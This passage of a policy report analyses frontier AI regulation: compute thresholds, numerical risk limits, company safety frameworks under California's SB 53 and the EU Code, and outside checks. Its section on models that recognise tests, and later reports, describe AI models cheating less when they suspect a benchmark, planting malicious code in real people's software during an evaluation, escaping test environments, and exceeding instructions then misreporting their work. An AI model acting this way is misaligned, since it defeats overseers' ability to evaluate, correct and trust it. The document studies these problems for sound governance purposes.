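The main objection is that a company can build a dangerous model without spending much. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company, as proof that a small firm can build a hugely influential model. They add that ordinary measures of size would bring in huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would leave out those companies, but it could still miss a small firm with an influential model. At $2 per chip-hour, the invented developer's training run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations costs about $333 million. If its other research cost less than $667 million that year, it would fall outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample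 rule despite exceeding every compute threshold in force. The rule would also have to define AI spending, and a company could probably classify some of its AI research as something else.

Recent proposals mix the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, keeps the 10²⁶ test and adds heavier duties for bigger companies, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The first of these tiers covers companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. One training run a year like the invented developer's would reach the spending figure. A regulator could raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them, which the regulator would need if efficiency keeps improving. The Governor of California went further in November 2026 and recommended baseline standards for all AI companies.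 That would give companies fewer ways to avoid the rules, but it would also put duties on firms that pose little risk.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest using compute, if at all, as a first filter that is easy to apply. That seems right, with two additions. Once a company passes the filter, its duties should also cover its smaller models. A regulator should also be able to designate a dangerous model from a company that doesn't pass the filter.

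### Open weights and models that stay inside the company

A developer can sell access to a model, publish its weights for anyone to download, or keep it for its own staff. The table shows what the rules would require of the invented developer for its large model in each case.

| Use of the model | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access | All the systemic-risk duties | Safety framework, public report at release, incident reports |
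| Publishing the weights | The same duties | The same duties |
| Internal use only | Duties apply if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU | Safety framework, regular confidential risk summaries, incident reports |

The EU exempts open-source developers from writing technical documentation and appointing a representative in the EU, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Developers lose these exemptions if their licence forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, or if their model has systemic risk. California has no exemption for open weights, because its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it.

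However, the same duties give less protection when a model's weights are published. A company that sells access can watch for misuse and block a customer, while one that has published weights often can't see who is using them. Someone who downloads the large model and trains away its safeguards would use far less than 8 × 10²⁵ operations, so they would probably not become a provider in the EU or a frontier developer in California. The original developer therefore has to assume, when assessing the model before release, that somebody will try to remove its safeguards.

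The two systems differ more on internal use. A model that only helps a company's researchers build its successor is probably not on the EU market, as the Commission interprets the term. But internal use is where AI systems might begin to build better ones with little human input, and where a model could evade oversight before any customer saw it. SB 53 requires large developers to address these risks in their frameworks and to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. These duties depend on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that sold and released nothing would have few duties under the law beyond reporting incidents and being truthful about catastrophic risk.

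## Setting a limit on risk and estimating where a model stands

Once a law covers a company, somebody has to decide how much risk the company may create. Any developer that releases a model accepts some level of risk, even if nobody has written it down. A risk limit states in writing the highest probability of harm above a certain size that a rule allows or a company accepts over a certain period, for example a 0.1% chance per year of a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people.

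*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examined how AI companies decide what to release and found no clear limits on risk. The companies had mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, but they could define it in terms of capabilities too. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a test that shows a model can do something dangerous doesn't show how often harm will follow. The paper therefore recommended that companies choose a risk limit first and use it to help decide where to set capability thresholds. Much of the research since then has gone into the arithmetic that connects risk limits to capability thresholds.

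### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A plane in constant flight would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million per year.

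For risks between two such figures, operators in many industries must keep adding protection until the cost of adding more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This means a company can't stop improving once its risk falls below the upper limit. Critics say "grossly disproportionate" is vague.

Limits for large accidents vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had apparently copied their figures from other industries. Copying is harder to defend for AI, whose benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Shipping regulators instead calculated how much economic benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, and applied the same ratio to ships. But they measured benefit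 by company revenue, which for AI would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

A limit also needs to specify which developers and dangers it covers together, and over what period. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast). They now allow 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is nearly the same total. An AI law that gave each developer its own limit of 0.1% a year would permit about 1% from ten developers, and separate limits for each kind of weapon would raise the total again. Counting only harm within 12 months suits a company's planning but would miss an attack by a terrorist who needs three years to build a weapon.

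For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute amount of risk that a model adds. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline for measuring this added risk is hard to choose. If it includes rivals' models, each developer can argue that its own model adds almost nothing, even though the models together add a great deal.

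The Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit on risk in aviation, and aircraft makers have to meet it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators do the same for AI through a democratic process, and Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice. A developer earns money from releasing a model, while strangers bear most of the harm if the release goes wrong. But neither California nor the EU has set a numerical limit on risk.

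Until a regulator sets limits on risk, Campos and colleagues would have developers publish their own and justify any significant departure from other industries' norms. Their example of a limit is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is a high risk to accept, even though such damage might not kill anyone.

### A risk model small enough to check by hand

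A risk model is a set of assumptions about how an ability could lead to harm, with a number for each step. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt an attack that would count as a catastrophe, and each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI. The expected number of catastrophes is then 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 a year, or one per century. If a new model makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed, the expected number rises by 0.04 to 0.05 a year.

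The developer's safeguards, such as refusing requests and blocking accounts, stop 90% of the added risk, so 0.004 remains. If the limit on added risk is 0.001 a year, the developer may not release the model yet. (For numbers this small, the expected number of catastrophes is almost the same as the probability of at least one.)

The factor of five is the hardest of these numbers to know. The table shows what happens if it is really 2 or 20.

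| How many times likelier an attempt is to succeed | Catastrophes added per year | Left after safeguards that stop 90% | Compared with the limit of 0.001 | Share the safeguards would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Just meets it | 90% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 4 times too high | 97.5% |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 19 times too high | About 99.5% |

Two honest experts could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Suppose the developer improves its safeguards until they stop 98%, and considers all three factors equally likely. The middle estimate is then 0.0008, which meets the limit. The average of the three is 0.0016, which exceeds it, because the factor of 20 raises the average. A rule has to specify which figure to compare with the limit, or developers will choose whichever one meets it.

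The other inputs are uncertain too. If the model encouraged 50 more groups to try, and the factor was 5, the expected number would rise to 150 × 0.0005 = 0.075. The model would then add 0.065, and safeguards that stop 90% would reduce that to 0.0065.

The developer can use the same arithmetic to work back from the limit to capability thresholds. With no safeguards, the model reaches the limit once it makes attempts 1.1 times as likely to succeed, so the developer must add safeguards at that threshold. If those safeguards stop 90%, the model reaches the limit at a factor of 2, so the developer needs a second threshold there, where the safeguards are no longer enough.

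Test scores don't measure such a factor directly, so experts have to judge which tasks a model could complete if it gave that much help, and those tasks become the test. Campos and colleagues give the example of asking experts which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. In their scheme, every test result that indicates more risk has a matching minimum for the safeguards, and a developer that can't meet it has to pause development.

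METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a concrete threshold of this kind. A model reaches it when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities and monitor for misuse. METR chose the threshold to represent a model that could carry out damaging attacks at no greater cost than human experts. That is a sensible level to worry about, but the threshold still isn't linked to a probability of harm, and METR warns that the template's safeguards may not be sufficient.

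### The EU's tiers

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to set risk tiers for each of the four systemic risks it names. Each tier is defined by a level of model ability, though a company may also include risk estimates or the model's tendencies. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company describes the safeguards each tier would need and estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next tier. For other systemic risks, it may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

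The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, improvements in the model after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. Suppose the invented developer with $800 million in revenue sets a tier at 60% on a test of hacking skill. Its engineers think better instructions and tools could add ten points to the model's score, so with a ten-point margin, the developer should treat a score of 50% as reaching the tier.

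A signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, and then reassess the risk.

However, the Code sets no limit on risk. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. In its view, the main protection is that companies define their risk tiers in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a launch. But the Code lets companies update their frameworks, so a company can still raise a tier that its next model is about to reach. It must record what it changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the new version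 within five business days.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) usefully proposes that a threshold in such rules should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. The EU's tiers could meet that standard, since two laboratories that run the same hacking test should get similar scores. But two companies may look at the same score and safeguards and disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so that judgement could not meet the standard.

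### Where the numbers come from

Capability tests are the cheapest source of evidence. They include sets of questions, practical tasks and red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. They can show that a model has an ability, but provide little evidence of how often people would use it or what would stop them. In the worked example, a test might show that a model can explain one step of an attack, but not that 100 groups a year attempt an attack or that most of them fail for lack of equipment.

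Controlled trials come closer to measuring the help a model gives, because they compare people who have the model with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. From June to August 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

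In the worked example, a factor of 1.4 would leave 0.0004 catastrophes a year after safeguards that stop 90%, well within the limit. A factor of 2.62 would leave 0.0016, which is over the limit. So even a careful trial with 153 people can't settle whether this imaginary model passes. The result may also understate the danger, because newer models are more capable and because small gains can multiply. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would become about 5.4 times as likely to succeed. The trial could not have ruled out an effect of that size, because so few people finished the sequence.

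No trial can cover every step of every attack, so modellers ask experts to estimate the rest. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask much narrower questions than Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, which asked about whole categories of harm. They choose tasks that represent five levels of AI ability, and experts estimate each input of the risk model at each level. For example, an expert might estimate how likely an attacker is to get past a company's defences with help from an AI model that can solve a particular hacking task. As in the Delphi study, experts can revise their first answers, and each gives a range as well as a best guess.

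This takes a lot of time, because one risk model may contain dozens of inputs. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to cyberattacks and recruited nine cybersecurity experts, who covered a single scenario. To produce estimates at scale, the team experimented with language models that simulated experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. These models belong to the class of systems whose danger they are estimating, so if such systems share a blind spot about what they can do, the estimates will have it too.

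### Chains and networks

Researchers have proposed two main ways to assemble these inputs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares them, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Both proposals' lead authors helped write the paper, so they know the methods well but are not neutral on whether risk modelling deserves more support.

Murray's and Barrett's teams use the scenario method, which is a longer version of the worked example. Modellers pick a representative attack and estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow. They first do this for a world without AI, then estimate how a model of a given ability would change each number. A computer runs the scenario thousands of times, each time drawing different values from the experts' ranges. This produces a spread of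 possible yearly damage instead of a single figure. It also shows which step holds attackers back most, and so where a safeguard would do most good.

The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each one's probability depends on the variables that lead to it. The variables can include the attackers' skill, the model's abilities and the strength of the defences. The network gives the probability that the danger exceeds a set level, and that probability could trigger an audit or a pause. When the modeller enters a new test result, the connected probabilities change. But a standard network can't represent feedback, such as defenders who improve after an attack, and it can become very large. If a variable depends on five others with three levels each, someone has to supply probabilities for 243 combinations, or 59,049 if it depends on ten.

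Both methods work poorly when inputs rise and fall together. A model that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it, yet most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If anyone who manages the first step also manages the other two, it succeeds once in ten. Modelling the connections properly takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45.

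A second problem is that a team can study only a few scenarios, so its total leaves out every attack that nobody thought of. Participants in the workshop therefore suggested treating many current estimates as lower bounds. An estimate below the risk limit then doesn't show that a model is safe, though one above it still shows that the model is too dangerous.

Validating a risk model is harder still because there is no record of AI catastrophes to check it against. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a small change in a poorly known input can alter the result substantially, as the table above illustrates. They suggest checking parts of a risk model against controlled trials, and they recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. Two of these might produce estimates of yearly damage that differ tenfold but still both show that customer checks would prevent more of it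 than output filters. That ranking may be enough for a company deciding what to build next, but it is not enough for a regulator deciding whether a release is lawful.

### Models that recognise tests

All of these estimates depend on how a model behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves in use. The simplest cause is that testers can miss capabilities that a determined criminal with better tools later finds. A test can also exaggerate the danger if it leaves out obstacles that attackers would face in practice. Other kinds of testing have similar errors, but a model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

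The British government's AI Security Institute tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one common form of oversight, a second AI system reviews a model's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. A model may write in that text that it suspects a test, but it may also detect a test without mentioning it.

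A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes how the model behaves. A small experiment by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that it sometimes does. On a task that tempts models to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and it tested only one sentence in one setting. Still, a tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the cheating almost fivefold. An error of that size in the factor was enough to change the verdict in the worked example.

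Anthropic has also looked for awareness of testing inside its models, using tools that partly reveal what a model is representing as it works. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can work out how large a safety margin to add.

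Bad behaviour also matters when the model thought it was in a test. During a British government evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence even when the model believed that nothing was real.

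Rules should therefore treat good behaviour in a test that the model recognised as weak evidence of safety, but still treat bad behaviour in such a test as a warning. The problem is worst for estimates of what a model will choose to do, and so for loss of control. It matters less for trials that measure what human volunteers can do with the model's help, although a model could in principle hold back there too.

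### Numbers or words

The best reason to set a numerical limit, even with inputs this poor, is that it forces a developer to reveal its assumptions. If a company reports that a model's risk is "moderate", a regulator has little it can challenge. If the company reports 0.001 catastrophes a year, the regulator can ask for the inputs to that estimate, such as a factor of 2, and consult experts who believe the factor is 5. A common unit also lets a company see whether it is spending heavily on a small danger and neglecting a larger one. And a company that has already published a limit will find it harder to decide, with a finished model and a launch date, that whatever risk remains is acceptable.

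But a number also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and these ranges are wide enough that it could do so without lying. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that none of them can steer the overall estimate. Even then, a regulator would have to check the reasoning case by case and might need to make its own estimates.

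It is also hard to show that a model meets a strict limit. Other industries accept a yearly probability of at most one in a million for an accident that kills 1,000 people. To meet that figure with a factor of 5, the safeguards in the worked example would have to stop 99.9975% of the added risk, and no existing test could show that they do. A developer is more likely to be able to show that it meets a limit of 0.001, but that is a thousand times looser than the limit in the most permissive of those industries. The limit a legislature could defend to voters may therefore be one that no developer can show it has met.

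Most of the proposals deal with this by combining the two approaches. In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) convened experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They favoured numerical tiers, with systematic descriptions in words where numbers fail. Until estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would let a risk limit inform decisions but not determine them. Under one of their options, a company whose estimate exceeded the limit would have to notify its board or the regulator, which might be able to veto the release. Under another, it would have to run more thorough tests.

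For now, numerical risk estimates seem best used to decide which models need closer examination. A law could set the limit on risk, require developers to submit the full range of their estimates with their reasons, and order a closer examination whenever a pessimistic but plausible estimate exceeds the limit. Capability thresholds would still settle most decisions, because people can check whether a model has reached them.

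Numerical risk estimates will probably be useful first for cyberattacks, because there are past attacks to count and experts who know each step. Loss of control has no such record, so a probability for it would mostly be a guess. METR's template instead defines a tier by what a model can do. A model reaches the tier if it more than doubles the speed of machine learning researchers, or if it completes, with 50% reliability, projects that take experts at least eight hours. A regulator could enforce that threshold without agreeing with the company or anyone else on how likely a disaster is.

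## Requiring companies to write and follow safety frameworks

A capability threshold matters only if someone at the company has to act when a model reaches it. Developers use safety frameworks to specify who acts and how. Twelve companies published these frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, before any law required them to.

### From a test result to a decision

Campos and colleagues proposed the central mechanism, which pairs each dangerous test result with a minimum level of safeguards and requires a company that can't reach that level to pause. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) call this an "if-then" relationship in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

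Take the invented developer's tier of 60% on a hacking test, with its ten-point safety margin. The developer's new model scores 54%, so the company has to treat the tier as reached. The framework then calls for filters that stop at least 95% of testers' attempts to get help with an attack. The testers make 400 attempts and 32 succeed, which means the filters stop only 92%, and the release has to wait. Engineers improve the filters, and in a second round 14 of 400 attempts succeed. The filters now stop 96.5%, and the release can go ahead. (With 400 attempts the true figure could still be slightly below 95%, so a careful framework would also specify how many attempts the testers make.)

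A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, so a framework also has to cover how the company secures the weights against outsiders, employees and a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. If these measures are not enough, Stelling and colleagues expect the company to produce positive evidence of safety, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The company might argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would hold even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

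A framework also has to name who makes the decision, and it should state who can overrule that person. In the example, the decision should belong to someone outside the product team, which has a launch date and customers waiting. Because all this is settled in advance, anyone with the framework can see that the developer has broken its own rule if it later releases a model whose filters stop 92%.

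### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 mostly requires a large developer to describe its approach, while the EU's Code requires a signatory to take particular steps and report on them.

| Subject | SB 53: the developer must | EU Code: the signatory must |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Publish how it defines and assesses them | Set measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin |
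| Safeguards | Publish how it applies them and reviews them before release | Put them in place, and proceed only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable |
| Theft of model files | Publish how it secures unreleased weights | Decide which attackers it must withstand, and build security to match |
| Responsibility | Publish its internal governance practices | Assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risk |
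| Release | Publish a report that summarises its risk assessments | Give the AI Office a full report on why the risk is acceptable |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days | Give the AI Office the new version within five business days |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the state sets no minimum for the content. An analysis of an earlier draft by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans. A developer could lawfully publish a threshold of 90% on the hacking test, as long as it then kept to that threshold.

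Compared with California's law, the Code gives the regulator more information and the public less. The AI Office receives the framework and the model report in full, but signatories have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California anyone can read the framework, although the developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The Code requires the model report by the time of release, but a company acting in good faith may file an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later.

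### How the existing frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across all 12 frameworks would have scored 51%.

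| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practices of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though this is the part that needs no new science. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers found three other areas weak across the industry. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

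The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. The criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom helped produce the ratings, so a company that manages risk well by another method would lose points. The 51% is harder to dismiss than the low median because it relies only on commitments that at least one company has already made.

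Several companies have revised their frameworks since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, judged that the newer documents were fuller but still had "weak teeth". Seven outside experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C−. xAI got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable.

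The index also covered who decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. xAI had no procedure linking a threshold breach to the release decision.

These ratings agree closely, but they are not independent, because the index grades frameworks under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues use. Mistral may also have a framework despite its F, since the Code lets a company give its framework to the AI Office without publishing the full text. The index also stopped collecting evidence two months before the EU could enforce its rules.

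### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's shelved model

In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. Version 3 no longer commits the company to doing this alone, mainly because of competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It now separates the steps it will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

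The Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to reverse the change. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks in general. The institute's position is consistent with its 2023 call for a pause in AI development.

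Anthropic's argument has some merit. If four companies are equally advanced and one stops for six months, the public still faces the risk from the other three, and the one that stopped has less money for safety research and less influence over the rules. But the same argument would excuse dropping any safeguard that slows a company down. A promise to pause is also most useful when rivals are advancing quickly, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Outsiders can't easily check whether a rival's protections are weaker.

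The change had no obvious legal consequence, because Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This separation is a predictable effect of making companies keep their published promises. The more a company could lose by making a promise, the stronger its reason to put the promise in a document the law doesn't cover, or to word it so loosely that nobody can prove a breach.

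OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is evidence that a company's internal process can stop a launch. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that tests found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then inaccurately report what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

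Cancelling a launch a few days before the month it was due is expensive, so the tests clearly influenced the decision. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, and OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. A model that customers loved but that gave good advice on pathogens would be a harder case. An outsider also can't tell from the phrase "the bar" what score the model needed, or whether the next model will face the same requirement.

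### Signs that a framework is failing

A regulator, journalist or customer can spot several kinds of failure by comparing a company's framework, its earlier versions and its release reports.

| Failure | What a reader would see |
|---|---|
| Vague thresholds | Words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no test or score, so that two careful readers disagree about whether a model has crossed the line |
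| Thresholds that lead to nothing | A result above the threshold, with no change to the safeguards or the release plan |
| Safeguards left for later | A promise to develop protections, with no minimum they must reach |
| Optional halting | "May consider" pausing, and no named person who can order it |
| Late revision | A new version dated between the test and the release, or soon after the release, with a higher threshold |
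| Release before the assessment is finished | Tests dated after the release, an interim report, or results from an earlier version of the model |
| Following rivals down | A safeguard that the company drops because a competitor released a similar model without it |

Late revision is the easiest of these to miss under California's rules. Suppose the invented developer gets its score of 54% on 1 March 2027. On 3 March it raises the tier from 60% to 75%, which the model no longer reaches even with the margin, and on 10 March it releases the model. SB 53 gives the company until 2 April, more than three weeks after the release, to publish the new framework and explain the change. The EU's AI Office would have the new version by 10 March, though perhaps only that afternoon. A legislature could close this gap by requiring a company to judge each model under the framework in force when testing began,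 unless the new version is stricter.

Companies can have good reasons to change a framework, because tests go out of date and companies learn. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation, and that when a company published no log of changes, outsiders had trouble telling whether it had made an honest update or weakened its commitments. A law can require companies to publish this log, which would take almost no work.

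A company may have a legitimate reason to release a model before finishing its assessment, such as a long trial with human volunteers that continues after launch. Its report should then state which tests were complete on the day of release and why they were enough. If the report summarizes a large hacking evaluation in two sentences and gives no dates, the reader has reason to suspect the tests were incomplete.

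### Disclosure, process or a state standard

A law can require a company to disclose and follow its own rules, to follow a process set by law, or to meet a safety standard set by the state. In the worked example, the developer's filters stopped 92% of attempts in the first round. Under a disclosure law, the developer could release the model then if its framework promised only "appropriate" filters. Under a process law, it would have to test the filters, record the 92% and justify its decision to the regulator, but it could still conclude that 92% was enough. If the state required 95%, the release would be illegal regardless of the framework.

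California began with disclosure partly because nobody was sure what the right rules were. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Developers have much of the expertise, so they design the practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. The lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the 2025 report that proposed this approach, so he has some stake in defending it. Still, the reasoning is sound for a field that changes this quickly, because a test written into law in 2025 might have been useless by 2026. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, as the ratings did.

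Lawmakers also settled on disclosure partly because it could pass. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in US states the most burdensome proposals for frontier models have failed, while more moderate ones have become law.

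SB 53's weakness is that each company writes its own rules and holds most of the evidence about whether it follows them. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Newsom conceded that the law "does a little, not enough".

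A process law such as the EU's is harder to evade, because a company can't omit a named risk or skip the assessment. It also works better than a fixed standard for dangers that nobody knows how to measure. The regulator sees each company's reasoning and can learn which methods work. But a company can complete every step and still release a dangerous model, and a regulator with a small staff may check that the documents are complete without judging the decision in them.

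By November 2026, California's government wanted to go further, and the Governor of California recommended baseline standards that the state would set instead of the companies. The stated reasons were that models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms in dozens of recent incidents, and that companies were increasingly using AI to build new AI. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which commissioned the proposals in September, also cited people's apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

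Supporters of state standards also argue that companies have a conflict of interest. ARI argues that developers' knowledge should inform the rules, but that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. Anthropic's change of policy strengthens the case for state standards. If pausing alone would put a developer at too great a disadvantage, a standard that also applies to its rivals removes much of that disadvantage, at least among companies that sell in the same state.

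A standard needs a test and a pass mark, and for several risks neither exists. No trial has established that filters should stop 95% of attempts rather than 90% or 99%. A company may also train its model or filters to do well on the official test without making them much safer. Standards also need skilled staff, a point the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made about a federal proposal to require government testing before release. Developers could release their models if the agency missed its deadline, so the requirement would be binding only if the agency had the capacity to test in time.

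As of mid-November, California had no substantive standard that a frontier model had to meet before release, Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Moses expected federal opposition to any binding requirement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

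The best choice is probably a process law with state standards for the few things that people can already measure. Security of the weights is a good candidate, because testers can try to steal them and the methods for protecting computer files are well established. Filters that stop models from helping with hacking could follow, with a pass mark that the regulator reviews every year. It is too early to set a pass mark for loss of control, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. For that risk, the law should require companies to look for the danger, record what they find and explain why they went ahead.

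## Having outsiders check what companies say

If a developer reports that its filters stop 96.5% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, the public has to rely on the developer's own account of how hard the testers tried. An outside assessor is an independent person or body that tests a developer's models or checks its claims. How much an assessor can establish depends mainly on what the developer or the law allows it to see.

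### What each kind of access can establish

The table applies four levels of access to claims that the invented developer might make.

| What the assessor gets | A claim it can test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
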